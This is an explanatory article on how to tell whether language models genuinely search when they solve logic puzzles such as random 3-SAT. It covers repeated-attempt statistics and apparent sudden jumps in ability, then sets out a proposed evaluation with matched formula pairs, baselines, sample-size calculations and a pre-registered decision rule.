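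Blind guessing can look like search because a checker discards the wrong answers. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a formula has 10 variables and three solutions, a random assignment satisfies it with probability 3/1,024, so 1,000 random assignments include a solution about 95% of the time. With 50 variables and 400 solutions, the chance that 1,000 guesses include a solution is about one in three billion. Repeated guessing could therefore plausibly explain a model's success on small formulas, but not on large ones with few solutions.

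Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this problem in *Beyond Pass@k*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a test set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per question, the model got every question right at least once. Random guessing among those 30 values would have a 97% chance of hitting the right answer to a question within 100 attempts.

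Their alternative is to count only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both score 50% with one attempt. If one success in ten attempts is enough, A scores 99.9% and B still scores 50%. If a problem counts only when the model solves it at least 80% of the time, A scores zero and B still scores 50%.

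On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the Qwen model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. After reinforcement learning with the KL-Cov method, the figures rose to 33.6% and 23.3%. The original model's successes were therefore mostly unreliable. Search can also succeed unreliably, since a backtracking solver that benefits from restarts may fail in most short runs. A learned shortcut, meanwhile, can be perfectly reliable on the instances it fits.

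Averaging over problems can also hide how quickly repeated attempts help on each one. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts by the Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula above predicts. Averaged over all problems, that chance fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems had extremely low success rates.

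Average success rises more slowly with extra attempts when the remaining unsolved problems are much harder. If half the problems have a success rate of 50% per attempt and the other half 0.1%, the average is about 50% after 10 attempts, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Independent guessing can therefore produce a slowly rising average, so such a rise doesn't show that a system is working its way through harder searches. Budget curves need to be separate for each instance, or at least for each step of the ladder.

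### One long attempt or many short ones?

Comparing one long attempt with many short ones of the same total length gives better evidence, because only the long attempt can build on its earlier steps. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Let Me Think!* on graphs made of a chain of junctions. At each junction, a short route and a long route lead to the next junction, and a third path is a dead end. The model must determine which of two target nodes is connected to the starting node.

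The researchers trained one small transformer on shortest paths and another on records of depth-first search, which follows a path until it gets stuck and then tries another. On the largest networks, the search-trained model always found a valid path, while the shortest-path model never did. Across network sizes, the shortest-path model's accuracy matched the probability of guessing correctly at every junction, which was 1 in 768 for the largest. More attempts helped it only as much as that probability implies, so the number it would need to match the search-trained model grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

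Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B. The models needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described how they would approach the problem. With fewer tokens, a majority vote over many attempts barely helped.

However, an advantage for long attempts shows only that later steps depend on earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same advantage for Gemma 3 on long tasks that only required it to carry out steps, where majority voting with the same number of tokens did not match one long chain of reasoning. To isolate search, a builder would also need to test a second puzzle, such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose solutions are about as long but follow a simple known rule.

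Many short attempts can also beat a real search. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models either on full depth-first searches or on correct solutions alone. They compared one long search from the first kind of model with many separate answers from the second, with equal computation. The search-trained model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles but worse on CountDown, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

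A CountDown game has only 1,152 possible search paths, and the model trained on solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the games it solved. It had learned to make good guesses, so it rarely needed to backtrack. The search-trained model had copied its teacher's inefficient search order. A system that loses to repeated sampling may therefore still be searching, but badly.

In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) tested more recent models on 57 olympiad problems that required full proofs. They measured each model's success rate within 200,000 tokens, then used the retry formula to predict its success rate with up to 1.6 million. The prediction fitted GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 well but not Claude Opus 4.8, for which extra tokens also helped turn a promising idea into a complete proof.

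Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a workable idea in any block of 200,000 tokens. Half the time, it completes the proof in the same block, and otherwise it does so in the next. Its success rate in a single block is 5%, so the retry formula predicts 34% after eight blocks. The true figure is 55%, because any proof left unfinished in the first seven blocks is completed in the following one.

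Hasan and colleagues measured the second stage separately by giving each model a proof sketch of at most 25 words. With this help, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within the first block, so its main difficulty was finding the idea. Its results fit the retry formula well, as would those of a search that periodically starts over. Blind guessing could also fit the formula, but it wouldn't produce valid olympiad proofs.

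The way a researcher lengthens an attempt can also affect accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) prompted three small models trained on R1's output to keep thinking after they had finished. Accuracy on mathematics problems could fall as the single attempt got longer, while using the same budget for separate attempts maintained or improved accuracy. Raising the token limit and letting the model stop on its own is a fairer test than forcing it to continue.

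### Are sudden jumps in ability real?

Large language models have sometimes seemed to acquire abilities suddenly, scoring near zero on a task until they reach a certain size and then improving sharply. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring method. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a fully correct answer counts, a model that gets each digit right with probability p scores about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%.

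Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jumps in performance became smooth curves. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models scored above chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They concluded that some reported sudden abilities were artefacts, but not that such abilities are impossible.

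Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* with evidence from more than 30 models they had trained. They compared the models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed at chance (25%) until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, started rising at about the same loss.

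*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks of the same design from different random starting points. On addition problems longer than those in training, the networks fell into separate better and worse clusters, even under a continuous score. A jump in performance between model sizes may therefore partly reflect which cluster each network landed in.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose an explanation of emergent abilities based on question difficulty. They tested 56 models on questions sorted into easier and harder groups. Among the smaller models, performance on hard questions at first got worse with scale, while performance on easy ones rose and then fell. These trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving, when it jumped. Plotting each difficulty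 level separately would have shown the changes hidden in the average.

On search problems, partial credit can make a system look closer to a solution than it is. Random guessing satisfies 87.5% of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula on average. Even an assignment that violates only one clause may be far from any solution, because solutions near the threshold lie in separate clusters. Partial-credit scores can help predict when a model will start to succeed, but confirming that it has succeeded requires checking its solution.

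### What a zero on hard instances means

A score of zero may be bad luck. If a model fails all 40 instances in a batch, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. More attempts narrow the range, but they can't reveal success rates much lower than one divided by the number of attempts.

The answers may also have been cut off. When Verma ran Nemotron 3 Ultra with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the provider's software never reported that an answer had reached the limit. But Verma checked the token counts and found that 45 of 171 responses had used at least 95% of it.

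Missing answers can cause the same confusion. Mistral Large 3 scored only 38% on Verma's satisfiable random formulas, but it gave no readable verdict on 58% of them, so it was right on about nine tenths of those it answered. Verma left GPT-OSS-120B out of the main comparison because it gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas. Evaluations should report wrong, missing and cut-off answers separately.

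A poor prompt can hide an ability altogether. Du and colleagues note that people thought language models couldn't solve the school word problems in GSM8K until researchers prompted models to write out their reasoning. For formulas, two simple checks are trying another notation and giving the model easy instances of the same length. If the model also fails on the easy instances, the trouble is probably in reading or bookkeeping.

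Hints can narrow down the cause further. Just as Hasan and colleagues supplied a proof sketch, a tester could give a model the correct values of a formula's backdoor variables. If the model then finds a solution, it can carry out the deductions but could not find the right choices within its budget. If it still fails, the score is weak evidence about its ability to search.

A score of zero is good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model gives complete answers to solvable instances, handles easy instances of the same length, and still scores zero when its budget is well beyond what a systematic search would need. Even then, the result applies only to that model as trained. Mirtaheri and colleagues started with a model that found valid paths on 21% of medium-sized networks and trained it further on its own successful attempts, some of which included backtracking, which its original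 training data lacked. After four rounds, it found valid paths on 92%.

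## How would such an evaluation be built?

The example design below tests whether a language model solves random 3-SAT formulas by search. It combines parts of the experiments described so far, but nobody seems to have run it as a whole.

### The claim

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% came with evidence of construct validity. Most benchmarks defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. It recommends defining the ability precisely, stating what the definition leaves out, and separately measuring any other skills the task requires.

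The evaluation tests the claim that, without tools and with up to 64,000 tokens per formula, this model uses search to find solutions to random 3-SAT formulas of up to 50 variables near the threshold. The claim is false if the model rarely gives valid assignments, or if a method that never undoes a choice does about as well.

The token limit must be high enough for the model to carry out a search. In tests by Kilby and colleagues, the solver Satz needed an average of 380 search steps on random formulas with 50 variables. A model that took as many steps would have about 170 tokens for each, including those used to work out the values that the step forces. A pilot run can show whether that is enough.

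### The formulas

Crawford and Auton estimated that half of random 3-SAT formulas with n variables are satisfiable when the number of clauses is

4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3).

For 50 variables, this gives 217 clauses. The builder makes the main set as follows:

1. Sample formulas with 50 variables and 217 clauses, and keep the UNSAT ones.
2. Reverse the sign of one literal at a time, in random order and restoring it after each try, until a reversal makes the formula SAT. Discard the formula if none does.
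3. Find the size of the smallest strong backdoor of both formulas in the pair, with Satz's simplification as the sub-solver.
4. Put the pair in the "small" group if both sizes are at most one, and in the "large" group if both are at least three. Discard the rest.
5. Write each formula in four versions, with new variable names and a new order of clauses and literals.

Step 2 keeps the number of clauses at 217, whereas deleting a clause would lower it. Step 2 also limits the test to UNSAT formulas that a single reversal can repair, so the results may not carry over to other UNSAT formulas.

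Step 3 takes little compute because the builder only needs to know whether a backdoor has one, two or more variables. Checking all 50 variables and all 1,225 pairs takes 5,000 runs of the sub-solver. Since Kilby and colleagues found an average size of about two, the builder needs a pilot run to check that both groups are common enough to collect. The builder should also confirm that solvers need clearly more conflicts on the large group, because otherwise comparing the groups can't reveal much.

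A second set varies graph structure instead. Verma compared Tseitin formulas on expanders with ones on ladders, but the ladders' corners had shorter clauses. Joining the two ends of the ladder into a ring removes the corners. A 32-vertex ring and a 32-vertex random graph with three edges at every vertex then both give formulas with 48 variables and 128 three-literal clauses, in which every variable appears four times positively and four times negated. The ring formula still has short resolution proofs, because adding the equations around the ring never produces an equation with more than five variables.

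Changing one vertex's label again gives each UNSAT formula a SAT partner. A random assignment has about a one in two billion chance of satisfying that partner.

Correct verdicts alone would be little evidence of search on this set, because a model could reach them by counting clauses. Each vertex labelled 1 contributes exactly one clause without a "not", and each vertex labelled 0 contributes none. Any formula in this family on a connected graph is therefore UNSAT exactly when the number of clauses without a "not" is odd. A pair should count as solved only if the model recognises the UNSAT formula and gives a valid assignment for the SAT one.

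A small third set reverses the usual link between density and satisfiability. Its formulas again have 50 variables, but the satisfiable ones have 235 clauses and the unsatisfiable ones have 200. At this size, the transition is gradual enough that both kinds are easy to find. A rule that classifies formulas as satisfiable below 217 clauses and unsatisfiable otherwise would get every formula in this set wrong.

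Two independent solvers label every formula, and a program checks the assignment given for each SAT label. In Verma's study, six solvers agreed on all 1,470 labels they produced, so a disagreement would probably mean there is a bug.

The generator's code can be public, but the seeds, which determine which formulas it produces, should stay private until the test is over. This follows advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators. The guide warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than they would on unseen data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that also withholds its test data from models before testing.

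### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results to expect from a system that searches, from systems that use each of three kinds of shortcut, and from a system whose main weakness is bookkeeping. Label bias is a preference for one verdict, and template recall is answering because a formula resembles a familiar one.

| Change | Search | Density cue | Label bias | Template recall | Bookkeeping errors |
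|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse one literal so that UNSAT becomes SAT | Verdict changes | Same verdict | Same verdict | Usually the same verdict | May miss the change |
| Larger backdoor, same size | Longer working, more failures near the token limit | No change | No change | No change | More errors if the working gets longer |
| SAT formulas denser than UNSAT ones | Little change | Verdicts mostly wrong | No change | No change | More errors on formulas with more clauses |
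| New names and order | Same success on average | No change | No change | Falls on well-known formulas | May depend on the order |
| Assignment required | Valid if the search found a solution | Almost never valid | Almost never valid | Valid only if the solution is familiar too | Often violates a few clauses |
| Higher token limit | More formulas solved | No change | No change | No change | Improves if the model rechecks its work |

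Renaming is mainly useful for the Tseitin formulas, whose edges can be numbered in order around the ring or at random. The random 3-SAT formulas are new, so a model has no familiar version to recall. For them, the four versions mostly measure how much a model's success varies between attempts at the same problem.

Real systems can fit several columns at once, and some patterns remain ambiguous. Suppose a model searches correctly but makes a mistake once in every 1,000 steps. Even with unlimited tokens, it would succeed less often on formulas with large backdoors, because they take more steps. Working that gets longer as the backdoor grows would still suggest search, whether the failures come from mistakes or from the token limit.

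Misreading the input is a more serious problem because it can hide a search completely. A separate checking task can measure misreading. The model receives a formula with a complete assignment and has to name the violated clause or say there is none. Half the assignments violate exactly one clause. If a model does badly on this task, its failure to solve formulas isn't evidence that it can't search.

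Equal success on formulas with small and large backdoors is also ambiguous, because both groups may be too easy or too hard, or the model may simplify formulas differently from Satz.

### Baselines

Fifty percent accuracy is too low a baseline for judging whether random formulas are satisfiable. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, trained classifiers on 61 properties of formulas, such as the balance between positive and negated variables. The formulas came in 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, and about half were satisfiable at each size. The classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time without solving the formulas, and they did no worse on large ones. A classifier trained only on 100-variable formulas worked about as well at every other size. A decision tree with three outcomes that used only two properties was right more than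 65% of the time.

One of those two properties was the ratio of positive to negative literals. The other came from a relaxed version of the problem in which variables can take values between true and false.

Matched pairs should remove most of this advantage, because reversing one literal out of 651 barely changes such properties. The builder should still train a classifier on several thousand pairs from the generator and test it on new ones, in case the pairs contain an unexpected cue. The builder can also use the same classifier to try to separate small-backdoor formulas from large-backdoor ones. If it succeeds, the groups differ in more than backdoor size.

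*SATfeatPy* (2022) is a program that computes many of these properties. The builder must leave out any that come from running a solver briefly, because the solver may solve a 50-variable formula in that time. An earlier classifier by Xu and colleagues used such properties and was right on 86% of formulas with 400 variables. The later classifier, which didn't use them, was right on 72% at that size.

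Four other baselines are needed:

- **Always "satisfiable".** This gets half of all verdicts right and no pairs.
- **Random guessing with checking.** With 50 variables, even a million guesses almost never include a solution.
- **A greedy method.** It sets each variable to match its more common sign, then changes one variable at a time as long as each change reduces the number of violated clauses. It never goes back on an improvement, so it shows how far a system can get without search.
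- **A simple local search.** WalkSAT, with a limit of a few hundred changes, shows how many formulas yield to a short search.

Formulas that the greedy method solves say little about search, so the report on the model should give its results on them separately.

### How many formulas?

Suppose the model solves 70% of the formulas in one group and 50% in the other. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level, known as 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average, each group needs about

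n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

formulas. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so n is 93. Smaller differences take many more formulas:

| Success rates | Formulas needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

An evaluation with 60 formulas per group, as in Verma's accuracy test on expander and ladder formulas, has only about a 61% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% accuracy.

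These figures assume independent formulas, and renamed versions of one formula aren't independent. Suppose each group has 24 formulas in four versions each, for 96 responses. If the model solves either all versions of a formula or none, each group has only 24 independent results, and the chance of detecting the difference is about 29%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the margin of error grows when the calculation accounts for related questions. On MGSM, a mathematics test made up of 250 questions in several languages, 2,500 in total, it became 1.88 times as large. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, it became about three times as large.

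The simplest remedy is to average the scores on the four versions and treat the average as one result, much as Es-sebbani and colleagues did with their six wordings. The extra versions still help because averaging reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance of the final score. More answers can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds, and reducing the variance further requires new questions.

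When two conditions use the same formulas, as with ordered and random numbering, a paired test is more sensitive than an unpaired one. McNemar's test uses only the formulas that the model solves under one condition but not the other. Suppose a model solves 30 formulas only with ordered numbering and 12 only with random numbering. If numbering had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 1% of the time.

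Testing several models or several differences also raises the chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared published scores for nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. A question-by-question comparison might have confirmed more of the gaps, but only the overall scores were public. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates.

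The test has 93 pairs in each of the four main groups, two formulas per pair and four versions of each formula, so it requires 2,976 responses per model. At up to 64,000 tokens per response, each model could generate about 190 million tokens.

### Running the test

The prompt should allow three answers: a satisfying assignment, "unsatisfiable", or "not settled". The third gives a model an alternative to guessing when it can't reach either of the others. It also helps distinguish a model that has ruled out every possibility from one that has only failed to find a solution.

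Zhao and colleagues' results on notation show that format can change scores greatly, so the builder should try several formats on formulas that won't be in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning prompts on the same items used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A builder with a generator can easily avoid it by producing new formulas for practice. The Network also advises evaluators to report the reasoning effort setting, which affects how long a model thinks. Its guide builds on a draft that NIST opened for public comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

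The main test runs with code execution and internet access turned off, and evaluators should check the logs to confirm that the model used neither. A second run allows code, so the model may call a SAT solver or write its own backtracking program to do the search. An evaluation should report both scores, since the second shows what people can get done with the model, but only the first is evidence about whether the model itself searches.

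**Time-outs and refusals.** Each response goes into one of six categories: solved, wrong, "not settled", refused or unreadable, cut off at the token limit, and failed for technical reasons. The builder reruns only the technical failures. In the main analysis, everything except "solved" counts as a failure, because the claim includes a token limit.

A score that covers only finished runs can be very misleading. GPT-5's pair score of 0.35 on 50-variable formulas covered only about a fifth of its runs. Depending on how the rest would have ended, the full score could have been from about 0.07 to 0.87.

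Verma left out runs that were cut off at the length limit when comparing the length of the working. A rank-based test can include these runs by ranking them equally, above all the runs that finished, because a run that reached the limit is at least as long as any that finished.

### A model that has trained on the generator

Private seeds prevent a model from memorising the test formulas, but it can still learn patterns in the formulas that a public generator produces. Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, because developers keep the methods that do well on popular benchmarks.

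Training on the generator's formulas doesn't make the claim false, since a model could learn to search from that training, as Pan and colleagues' small models did. It matters how far the learned method carries over to other formulas, and the builder can test this with two more sets, keeping both the formulas and the programs that generate them private. One set comes from a different source, such as timetabling problems translated into 3-SAT, with similar numbers of variables and clauses. The other uses the public generator's method with 60 or 70 variables.

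A model that does well only on the public generator's formulas has probably learned something specific to them. If it also does well on the timetables but fails with a few more variables, it may have a search procedure that works only up to a certain length, as those small models did. Longer formulas also need more tokens, so the token limit has to rise with formula size. Otherwise, the model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

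### From results to a verdict

The builder should publish the predictions and the decision rule, with a date, before running the model. Verma recorded a rule for the accuracy test but can't show that it came before the results. The rule was also ambiguous because it required a tenfold difference in solver effort between expanders and ladders but didn't say at how many sizes. Only two of the six sizes showed that difference.

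For this design, the rule might be:

- **Supported:** in both backdoor groups, the model gives valid assignments for at least 20 percentage points more of the SAT formulas than the greedy method does, and its working is significantly longer in the large group.
- **Rejected:** in either group, it beats the greedy method by less than 10 points, although it does well on the checking task.
- **Undecided:** anything else.

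Suppose the greedy method solves 15% of the SAT formulas in the small group and 5% in the large group, while the model solves 88% and 68%. The median length of the model's working also grows from 22,000 to 41,000 tokens. These results would support the claim. If the model also answers "not settled" for most of the UNSAT partners, it can find solutions but can't prove that none exist, much like WalkSAT.

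Now suppose the model solves 90% of one group and 89% of the other, with working of the same length in both. This result is inconclusive because the model clearly finds solutions that the greedy method misses, but backdoor size makes no difference to its performance. The next step would be to try larger formulas or another measure of difficulty.

If it solves only 18% and 7%, the claim is rejected for this model at this token limit, even if most of its verdicts are right. A later run with a higher limit would test a different claim and need new formulas.
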